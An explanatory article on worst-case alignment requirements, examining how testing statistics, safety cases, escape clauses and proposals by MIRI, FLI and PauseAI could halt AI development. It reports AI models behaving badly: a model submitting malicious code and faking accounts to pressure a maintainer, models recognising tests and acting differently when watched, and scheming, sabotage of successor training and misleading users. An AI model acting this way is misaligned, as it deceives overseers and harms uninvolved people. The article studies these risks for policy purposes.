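# Worst-case alignment requirements as conditions that pause AI development

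## What the requirement is and when it halts development

A worst-case alignment requirement is a proposed condition on the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Before its systems pass a stated level of capability, a developer must show that the systems would not cause a catastrophe even if they were trying to deceive the people who built them. The condition is meant to address scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Versions of this requirement appear in company safety policies, proposals for regulation and the debate over whether to pause AI development.

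The requirement's most disputed feature is that it can cause a de facto pause as a side effect. If nobody knows how to produce the required evidence, development stops at the stated level, even though the wording doesn't order a stop. Whether this happens depends on what counts as evidence and on several features of the rule that are easy to overlook.

### Two kinds of evidence

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests new models, uses "alignment" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it. The institute had to explain a failure in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had authorized this. No real-world harm followed, but the model had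 targeted people who had no part in the tests.

Most of what developers know about alignment comes from observing how systems behave. They score a model's answers to thousands of prompts, hire red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), and read logs of real use. This is typical-case evidence, which shows that a system behaves well on the inputs and tests it usually gets. Worst-case alignment assurance is much stronger evidence, enough to conclude that a system will not cause a catastrophe even on untested inputs and even if it is trying to deceive its developers.

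The worst-case standard began as a research method. In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this rest on guesses about what neural networks happen to learn and how they behave in new situations. Christiano wanted to avoid relying on these guesses by solving the problem "in the worst case", which meant finding competitive training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

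In late 2021 Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, separated several reasons for worst-case thinking that people often confused. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even if they don't think this likely, because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A different reason applies when there is an adversary. If ten clever people check the plans of an unaligned AI, Shlegeris argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, so blocking most of its options achieves little. But no adversary is steering the training process toward producing a deceiver, so the question there is how often training produces one.

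The difference matters to a regulator because it changes what evidence is needed. Ordinary statistics might one day support the claim that few training runs produce deceptive models. But a long record of good behaviour does little to show that a deceptive model could not get past the checks, since such a model would also have reason to build that record. Worst-case assurance therefore needs either an argument that holds even if the model is deceptive, or evidence that a deceptive model could not have faked.

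The worst-case standard is also logically stricter than an average-case one. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* observed that any system acceptable in the worst case is acceptable on average, because the average outcome cannot be worse than the worst one, but the reverse does not hold. Christiano could accept such a demanding target because a research programme can continue while it falls short, whereas a developer who misses the same target under a binding rule has to stop.

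### What clean tests can show

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how far apart the two kinds of evidence are. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs and a tester tries *n* independent inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%. Medical researchers have used the same rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials but could still occur.

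*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published AI safety tests. The smallest test in the table below is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, and 2,100 is the size of the largest suite in Kaur's review. The last column gives the chance that a system that fails once in 10,000 inputs would pass with no failures.

| Independent tests, all clean | Failure rate supported (95% upper bound) | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 fault goes unseen |
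|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.01% |

These figures are good enough for harms that are fairly common and bearable, and Kaur defends testing on that ground. If a fault appears on 1% of inputs, a test that requires 299 prompts without a failure has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system. The figures are much less reassuring for catastrophes, because even one is too many and a widely used system may handle many millions of requests a day.

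*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, cites the US limit for aircraft of at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. Supporting that figure with clean flights alone would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers don't rely on flight hours alone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are one step among many. This approach is much harder to apply to neural networks, because training rather than design produces most of their behaviour.

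The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests, but test writers usually produce prompts in families, from a modest number of templates. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 3,000 prompts count as only about 880 independent ones under Kaur's correction, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Skilled attackers, though, can learn far more per attempt than a fixed list of prompts allows. If a red-team campaign succeeds against nine in ten dangerous systems but only one in ten acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list aimed at a one-in-1,000 fault would need about 4,400 prompts with no sign of the fault to provide equally strong evidence.

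Somebody has to measure the "nine in ten" figure on a reference system already known to be dangerous. The figure applies to a new system only if that system responds to the campaign as the reference did, so it does not apply to a system that recognises the campaign and holds back.

All test results have the same weakness. They bound the failure rate *under test*, and applying that bound to real use requires assuming that the two are alike in the relevant ways. In Kaur's counterexample, a system behaves harmfully only in situations that almost never arise in testing but almost always arise in use. The system can then keep passing tests indefinitely, and the results place no limit on the harm it does in use.

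A system that can tell tests from real use could behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test and do harm whenever it does not. If it passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the results would support the conclusion that it mistakes a test for real use less than 0.1% of the time. Getting better at recognising tests would improve its test record, but its failure rate in real use could still be anything up to 100%.

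Current systems often recognise tests and seldom mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, reports that in UK government testing, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, and disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Recognition is a problem if it changes behaviour, and Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that it does: covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research (2026), has since warned that a model capable of both deception and test recognition may try to look benign during evaluation and act differently after release.

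Figures for a newer model leave the size of the effect open. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviewed the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Readouts of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The report gave little indication of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on those choices. These figures therefore don't show that clean test results for current models are worthless, but nobody knows how much to discount them, and a worst-case standard does not allow a guess.

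### The threshold, the safety case and the burden of proof

A worst-case alignment requirement takes effect at an assurance threshold, the level of capability at which developers must have worst-case assurance of a model's alignment before going further. Below that threshold, they need only show that a system, such as a spam filter, could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who helped draft the company's safety policy, explained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that testers can use fine-tuning and careful engineering to establish fairly reliably what a model could do if it tried, but do not yet know how to establish what it *would* try to do. Once a model might be able to take over, developers can no longer rely on its inability to cause a catastrophe, so they have to solve this second problem before continuing.

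Proposals set the threshold at different points. AI Futures Project is confident that AI development should be slowed aggressively from about the point when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP; version 3.0, February 2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets its most demanding threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Beyond that point, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative.

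Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

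*Safety Cases* (2024) groups the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories: inability (it could not cause a catastrophe), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (it would not cause a catastrophe even though it could) and deference (credible AI advisers judge it safe). Past the threshold, inability arguments are normally no longer convincing. Control arguments then have to show that the safeguards would hold against a system that is looking for gaps in them. Trustworthiness and deference arguments both rely on evidence that an AI system may have influenced. Anthropic makes a related point about its top threshold, at which AI systems might be doing much of the research used to assess their own risk, and analysts would have to treat key evidence as suspect.

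The rule must specify what happens when a safety case is inconclusive. Under "continue unless shown dangerous", the developer proceeds until someone demonstrates a hazard. Under "stop unless shown safe", the developer waits until it has demonstrated safety. The two defaults give the same answer when the evidence is decisive, but they can differ when it is not. For example, 3,000 clean tests of a system that may be able to recognise tests establish neither danger nor safety. The developer could proceed under the first default but would have to wait under the second.

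Worst-case requirements use the stricter default. *Affirmative safety* (2024), from groups at UC Berkeley and in Canada, proposes that developers present evidence that they keep risks below a regulator's limits, both when developing high-risk systems and when releasing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a similar view in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if a private company could kill everyone should its safety case fail, the case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also argues that proceeding without a neutral third party's certificate should be illegal.

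One way to decide how much proof to require is to compare the harm of approving an unsafe system with the harm of a needless delay. Kaur assumes that the unsafe approval is 100 times worse and that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Clean tests must then shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a fault rate of 0.1% from one half as high takes about 9,200 clean tests, and at a fault rate of 0.01% it takes about 92,000. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two harms, so if an unsafe approval is a million times worse than a delay, instead of 100 times, the requirement only triples. Catastrophic faults are beyond the reach of testing mainly because they are rare.

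### From a requirement to a halt

The inference itself looks short. A rule forbids development past the threshold without worst-case assurance, nobody can supply the assurance, and so development stops at the threshold. In practice the conclusion follows only if all of these hold at once:

1. No available method meets the standard at the threshold.
2. The rule blocks training or internal deployment, and not just release.
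3. The reviewer refuses weak arguments.
4. No escape clause applies.
5. Nobody rewrites the rule when it binds.

There is little room to dispute that current methods cannot guarantee alignment, although people disagree sharply about how long this will remain true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated in December 2026 that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. But whether an adequate method exists depends on the standard it has to meet. AI Futures Project gives, as an example, a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. The group itself notes that this risk is enormous by aviation standards, and a developer might meet such a limit with evidence that falls well short of worst-case assurance.

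It is easy to get a rule's coverage wrong, because the AI literature on safety cases developed around release. Feakins and colleagues criticise it for arguing mostly that a finished system is safe to deploy, with little on earlier decisions. Much of the danger may come before release, during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model within the company, including for research on its successors. Anthropic expects sabotage to be a concern first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety. A rule that covers training can still leave out other sources of progress. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI policy, described a "partial pause" that would ban large training runs but not post-training improvements, better algorithms or more hardware.

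Under safety-case-based pacing, development stops whenever reviewers find a developer's safety case unconvincing, so the system depends on the reviewers' judgement. AI Futures Project, which favours this system in its ideal form, expects companies to press reviewers hard and thinks it difficult to build an institution that withstands the pressure. Bias in a reviewer's judgement is also hard to prove. The alternative is direct limits, which restrict the inputs to AI research, such as computing power or the use of new models, regardless of any safety case. The group's examples include a rule that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which an auditor can check much more easily than a safety argument.

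An escape clause lets a developer drop a safeguard if competitors go ahead without it. AI Futures Project, for example, would relax a US risk limit if China sped up. Such a clause can be sensible because a company or country that pauses alone may give the lead to the least careful competitor. But it also means that a pause lasts only as long as competitors hold back too.

Finally, the rule has to stay in force once it halts development. Voluntary policies are the most vulnerable because the company that wrote the rule can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In January 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that no AI company was likely to hold back on its own just because it lacked such a safety case. Legislatures can also amend statutes, though they move more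 slowly than companies.

A hypothetical example shows how much each condition matters. A country has one leading developer, Tarn Systems. The law forbids anyone to train or use a system that could replace a team of AI researchers, whether inside or outside the company, unless a state reviewer accepts worst-case assurance for it. The company already sells Tarn 4, which is just below that threshold, and forecasts that Tarn 5 will be above it.

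Tarn files a safety case with three pieces of evidence, all gathered from Tarn 4 and smaller trial versions of Tarn 5: 3,000 clean tests, a monitoring system that caught 97 of 100 staged sabotage attempts, and a study of the models' internal activity that found no sign of hidden goals. The reviewer answers that the models may have recognised that they were being tested, that a cleverer system would look for the kinds of sabotage the monitor missed, and that no one has ever tried the internal study on a system known to be hiding something. The reviewer refuses approval, and Tarn 5 never begins training. Customers keep using Tarn 4 and the safety staff keep working, but the country's most capable AI does not advance, even though no official has called this a pause.

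Suppose Tarn's situation is the same, except that researchers can now read a model's goals from its internal activity and have shown that the technique works on dozens of models in which outsiders hid goals as well as they could. Tarn spends four months applying it, the reviewer is satisfied, and training begins. The requirement has cost the company some money, but it has halted development only for the kind of wait that any licence involves.

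If no method exists for meeting the requirement and the law covers only release, Tarn can still train Tarn 5, keep it inside the company and use it to develop Tarn 6. The public would see that Tarn had stopped releasing models, while their capabilities rose faster than before. This may well be worse than having no rule, because an untested system would be working on its own successor and few outsiders could watch.

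If full coverage is restored but a different reviewer accepts the 3,000 clean tests as proof of a failure rate below 0.1%, without asking whether the models recognised them as tests, Tarn 5 goes ahead with a certificate. That certificate rests on typical-case evidence, even though the statute still requires worst-case assurance.

In the next case, the reviewer is still strict, but the law has an escape clause. Six weeks after the refusal, a foreign rival announces a system above the threshold, and Tarn invokes the clause and starts training. If the rival's law has a matching clause, Tarn's move releases the rival from any remaining restraint. With such a clause in both laws, a rumour might be enough to start both companies training.

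In the last variation, the requirement has no escape clause, but parliament is under pressure. Tarn's share price has fallen, and a minister complains that the country is losing its lead. After three months, parliament replaces "even if the system is trying to deceive its developers" with "in normal conditions of use". That summer, Tarn 5 passes the tests it failed in spring, although the system has not changed.

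The wording of a requirement is not enough to predict a halt, because a halt needs all five conditions and can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. The conditions are probably not independent, though, because the cost of a halt affects the reviewer, the escape clause and the legislature, so those conditions will tend to hold or fail together. The chance of a halt could therefore be well above a third, but never above 80%.

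### Halts that end and halts that do not

When the reviewer turned Tarn down, nobody could have said how long the halt would last. A conditional pause is a commitment or rule to stop if a stated condition arises and to resume when stated safeguards are in place. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger urges people who want a pause to say what would end it and to write that into RSP-style policies. He adds that people who want a permanent stop could use the same kind of policy by setting thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

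The same wording can therefore produce either a temporary halt or a permanent one. The halt lasts until someone finds a method that meets the standard, so it is permanent if no such method is possible. Suppose Tarn's reviewer required a mathematical proof that Tarn 5 will not cause a catastrophe on any possible input. The proof would need an exact definition of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to write, so Tarn could double its safety staff every year without getting closer to a licence.

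The two halts look the same from outside on the first day. One way to tell them apart is to review a system that everybody agrees is harmless. If even that system fails, the standard works as a ban. Another is to check whether the rule permits the research that would end the halt. Alignment researchers may need to experiment on systems close to the threshold, and a rule that forbids those experiments can make the halt permanent even if the problem is solvable. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" dangerous development from "green-lighting" it once it is safe enough, and wants a restraint regime to include plans for both and for safety research in between. Carlsmith also doubts that formal proof or near-universal consensus is the right bar for lifting a halt, since waiting has risks of its own.

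In an intermediate version, which Carlsmith considers the most reasonable form of restraint, the requirement applies afresh at each new level of capability. Meeting it once would not guarantee meeting it again. The technique that cleared Tarn 5 might fail on Tarn 6 if Tarn 6 has learned to disguise the internal activity that the technique reads. Development would then go forward in stages, with halts of unpredictable length between them.

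In 2023, Hubinger proposed that policies state openly that nobody yet knew which safety measurements would be good enough for a model capable of takeover, and that they keep an "explicitly empty hole" for those measurements until research could fill it. A developer that reached the threshold before the hole was filled would have to wait. Whether the wait could ever end would depend on which measurements the policy's writers, or a later government, eventually required.

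## The case for accepting the halt

Some people support the requirement because it would cause such a wait. They believe companies should already have stopped trying to build AI that outperforms people at everything, and requiring worst-case assurance would be one way to make them stop. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, argued in the early debate over scaling policies that in a saner world, all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every area, would already have ended. They wrote that continuing carries a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.

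They were hostile to policies like Anthropic's RSP, even though such a policy can cause a halt. They thought it lets companies tell politicians that there is an acceptable way to continue, while many of the people who praise it think privately that everything should stop. One reader objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without being dishonest. The disagreement is partly about whether to campaign explicitly for a halt or for a standard that nobody can yet meet. The main proposals for a halt are explicit, but most of them also describe what would end it, so they raise the same questions about evidence as a worst-case requirement does.

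### Why the burden falls on the builder

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft international agreement. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by distinguishing disasters that humanity could probably survive from one that it could not. People would still be there to respond if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon or if automation wrecked an economy, but nobody could correct the mistake if an AI system permanently took power from people.

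Engineers have made most technologies safer by studying what went wrong, as when investigators examine a plane crash and the manufacturer changes the design of later aircraft. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, developers have to get the first such system right without having seen one fail.

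Nobody knows how to meet a worst-case alignment requirement. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and no engineer can edit those weights to give a system a particular goal, or predict with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues argue that the problem is not close to solved because easier ones remain open. Users can still trick leading models into producing what their developers tried to prevent, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and mislead users despite developers' efforts to stop this.

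These examples show that companies lack reliable control over today's systems, but not that a more capable system would try to take over. A model that a user can trick complies too readily with the wrong person, which is a different fault from scheming, and fixing one may not fix the other. But under the "stop unless shown safe" default, the lack of reliable control is enough to justify a halt.

A substantial risk of catastrophe is enough to justify that default. The argument doesn't need the stronger prediction in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Anthropic's chief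 executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In fields such as the nuclear industry, governments impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and could cause millions of times fewer deaths. A takeover would also be irreversible, whereas a government could end a halt that proved unnecessary.

These percentages are guesses by people with no record of forecasting such things. Still, the argument from a small chance of enormous harm would apply to few technologies. The possible failure must be both total and irreversible, and a substantial share of the field's own experts must put its probability at 10 percent or more. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology and make an exception only for superintelligence.

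Waiting for clearer signs of danger is risky because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a plan to stop just short of the danger could easily fail. Stopping late also makes enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control what people do with it as well as who may train another. When the draft appeared, its drafters concentrated on training because they thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since, and a treaty signed now would probably need some of the more intrusive controls that the drafters had hoped to avoid.

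### What the MIRI agreement would do

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can forecast it, so the rules limit computing instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

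The upper limit is well below the scale companies had already reached. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using those models, but training new ones at that scale would require an exemption from the treaty's technical body, which could grant one for uses such as medicine or safety testing. These limits are direct, so even a developer with an excellent safety case for a large general model would have to wait until the limits changed.

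To enforce the limits, each country would have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the training ban with a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be slow.

That margin shrinks as methods improve. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and those sixteen unmonitored chips could produce it in a week. The trend has already loosened the draft's limit. It would have made training about four times as efficient between August 2025 and December 2026, so a run at the limit would now achieve roughly what took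 4 × 10²⁴ operations then, about the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

This is why the draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

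Inspectors could track chips more easily than ideas. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. In declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras and power readings, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Intelligence agencies can probably already find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but one with fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

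To monitor research, the draft relies on interviews, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. The leading companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers, so governments could plausibly track many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a pause fails because nobody can verify frontier capability, and that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. Its example is the US Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. The example shows the limits of restraining one company. The MIRI draft avoids this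 problem by covering every large cluster, and it doesn't rely on verifying capability. The spread of knowledge is a more damaging objection, because the draft's computing limits hold only as long as its research ban does.

The draft's inspection procedure is another weakness. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, must agree unanimously before a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still spy, and the draft also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

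The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified, possibly after decades, if alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve and there were an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would also have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a single, globally monitored project would build the superintelligence. World leaders might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the discussion around the draft, not in its fifteen articles. Under the articles, the halt continues until the United States and China both agree to change it, and a conference every three years reviews how the agreement is working.

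### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text, had appeared a few weeks earlier, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is strong buy-in from the public.

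The institute, a nonprofit, attracted an unusual range of signatories. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, also signed. More than 2,000 people had signed at the launch, and the count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo.

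These figures show that the demand is popular well beyond AI researchers. They provide little evidence about either condition, because people who support a prohibition today haven't said what would change their minds.

Defenders read the two conditions as a promise that the prohibition can end, and the last two words of thezvi's title suggest the same reading. Critics see a prohibition that nobody could ever lift, because the signatories don't specify how broad the consensus has to be, whose buy-in counts, or who decides. The phrase "not lifted before" supports the critics, since it makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, and a government could accept that both hold and still keep the prohibition. Defenders can point out that the signatories ask for consensus, which is a lower bar than proof, and don't require unanimity.

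The first condition is more demanding than it seems, because it requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* misquoted it as a consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely". A good alignment method might be enough to show that safe development is possible. To expect that it will happen, scientists would also need some confidence in the companies and governments doing the work, and in whoever was supervising them.

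The open-ended wording fits a view that people at the institute had already put forward in the 2023 argument over scaling policies, which is that a pause may well end but nobody should presume it will. A company that stops "until" it has the right safeguards is still under competitive pressure, which now gives it a reason to declare the safeguards adequate. It may also be impossible to make the next generation of systems safe. On this view, outsiders should set the limits, and the developer should have to show them that going further is safe before it proceeds.

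### PauseAI and approved training runs

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for a global pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The next version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2025) described the pause as temporary and applied it to general AI models with more than a trillion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) or more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training. It also covered models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which leading models passed that score long ago.

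Some training would continue, but an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve or refuse each new run above a certain size. It could approve a run of a general system only if its safety "can be guaranteed". This licensing condition is close to the worst-case requirement, and the expected result is a global pause, because the agency would refuse nearly all applicants.

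PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains why the group wants an agency to be able to approve some training runs during a pause. Many people believe that researchers have to study increasingly capable systems to learn how to make them safe, so a pause without exceptions might never produce the knowledge needed to end it. But the agency can approve a run only if its safety is assured, and the purpose of the run may be to find out how to assure safety.

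Inability arguments would avoid this problem for a while. The agency could approve a somewhat larger model in an isolated facility, and researchers could learn from it before asking for the next, until they reached the assurance threshold. If they were still stuck then, PauseAI suggests trying to augment human intelligence with other technologies.

The group names more than one condition for resuming development, and the standards are very different. At one point it asks for "a good enough consensus" that people know how to develop aligned AI, however powerful, and for systems for doing so carefully and democratically. Elsewhere it says development should resume once "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Experts could reach a good enough consensus from strong but incomplete evidence, while a demand for proof could make the halt permanent, as it would have for Tarn.

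Its later proposals put more weight on consent. PauseAI (2026) would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, including because they object to the values its makers gave it. The halt could then continue even after the alignment problem was completely solved.

### Whether anyone could tell that the conditions had been met

The proposals differ in what they require and in who would decide.

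| Proposal | What has to be true before development resumes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Suggested: a years-long record of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, one monitored project | The United States and China, unanimously |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not stated |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency, with a veto for a coalition of countries |

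Public consent is the easiest of these to recognise. A legislature can vote, or a government can hold a referendum with a majority fixed in advance. Choosing the public is difficult, because a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos who had no vote on it. Consent also isn't evidence of whether the system is safe, since voters could approve a dangerous system after a good advertising campaign, or refuse a safe one because they expected to lose their jobs. It is reasonable to require consent, but only alongside a test of safety.

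Scientific consensus is harder to recognise, but an agency could test for it by repeating the 2023 survey every year and deciding beforehand what result would count, such as fewer than one respondent in twenty giving a 10% chance of disaster. It would have to choose respondents carefully, because many of the best-informed people work for companies that would profit from restarting. If the halt lasted for decades, there would also be fewer people with experience of frontier systems to choose from. Researchers who never thought superintelligence dangerous would count toward the consensus from the start, although no evidence had persuaded them. Requiring near-unanimity would reduce that problem but would let a small group of pessimists prolong the halt indefinitely.

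A consensus is also only as reliable as the reasons behind it, and the best reason would be a method that researchers had validated. Part of the validation is easy to observe, as in the variation on Tarn's case where outsiders hid goals in test models. The years-long record that Scher and colleagues suggest could work similarly. Before each approved run, alignment researchers would publish predictions of how the new model would behave in unfamiliar situations, and an agency would score them. After ten years of mostly correct predictions, a sceptical government could check the record for itself.

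The record would still not include tests on a superintelligence, because nobody can try a method on one before it exists. Under the MIRI limits, the new test models would be smaller than those of 2025. Someone would have to judge whether a method that worked on weaker systems would keep working on one able to defeat it. Every exit condition would require that judgement. Under a consensus condition, a larger group of people would make it.

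The conditions that are easiest to recognise therefore tend to be the least informative about safety. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and review processes. Anybody could tell when that had happened, but the agency could be fully staffed and have excellent rules before anyone knew how to align a superintelligence.

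### The charge of a permanent ban

Alongside its temporary pause, the same bill would prohibit superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The sponsors' summary gives no condition that would end the prohibition. This helps in judging the accusation that these proposals are permanent bans in disguise, because the bill states its open-ended ban explicitly and separately from its pause.

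The MIRI agreement has a different intent. Its drafters describe a stage for working on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence and a later stage for using the solutions, and MIRI says the agreement would buy "breathing room". The Statement's conditions are vague, but there is no reason to think they are impossible to meet. The accusation is stronger against PauseAI where it asks for guarantees or provable safety. An agency that took those words literally might never approve anything, so PauseAI would do better to keep to its own phrase about a good enough consensus.

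PauseAI openly says that alignment may be unsolvable, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The halt could therefore be permanent, but that is not obviously a fault in the proposal. If nobody can align a superintelligence, a critic who objects to waiting forever has to defend building an unaligned one. A more reasonable objection is that the problem might be solvable and the halt might prevent people from solving it.

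The MIRI draft is vulnerable to that objection. Alignment researchers could study existing models and apply for exemptions, but they could not routinely train more capable models, and some of their work on training methods might count as restricted research. Scher and colleagues reply that the early AI systems people hope to use as alignment researchers may be too weak to solve alignment, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. If researchers can learn much of what they need only from more capable systems, the draft's restrictions could prolong the halt by many years.

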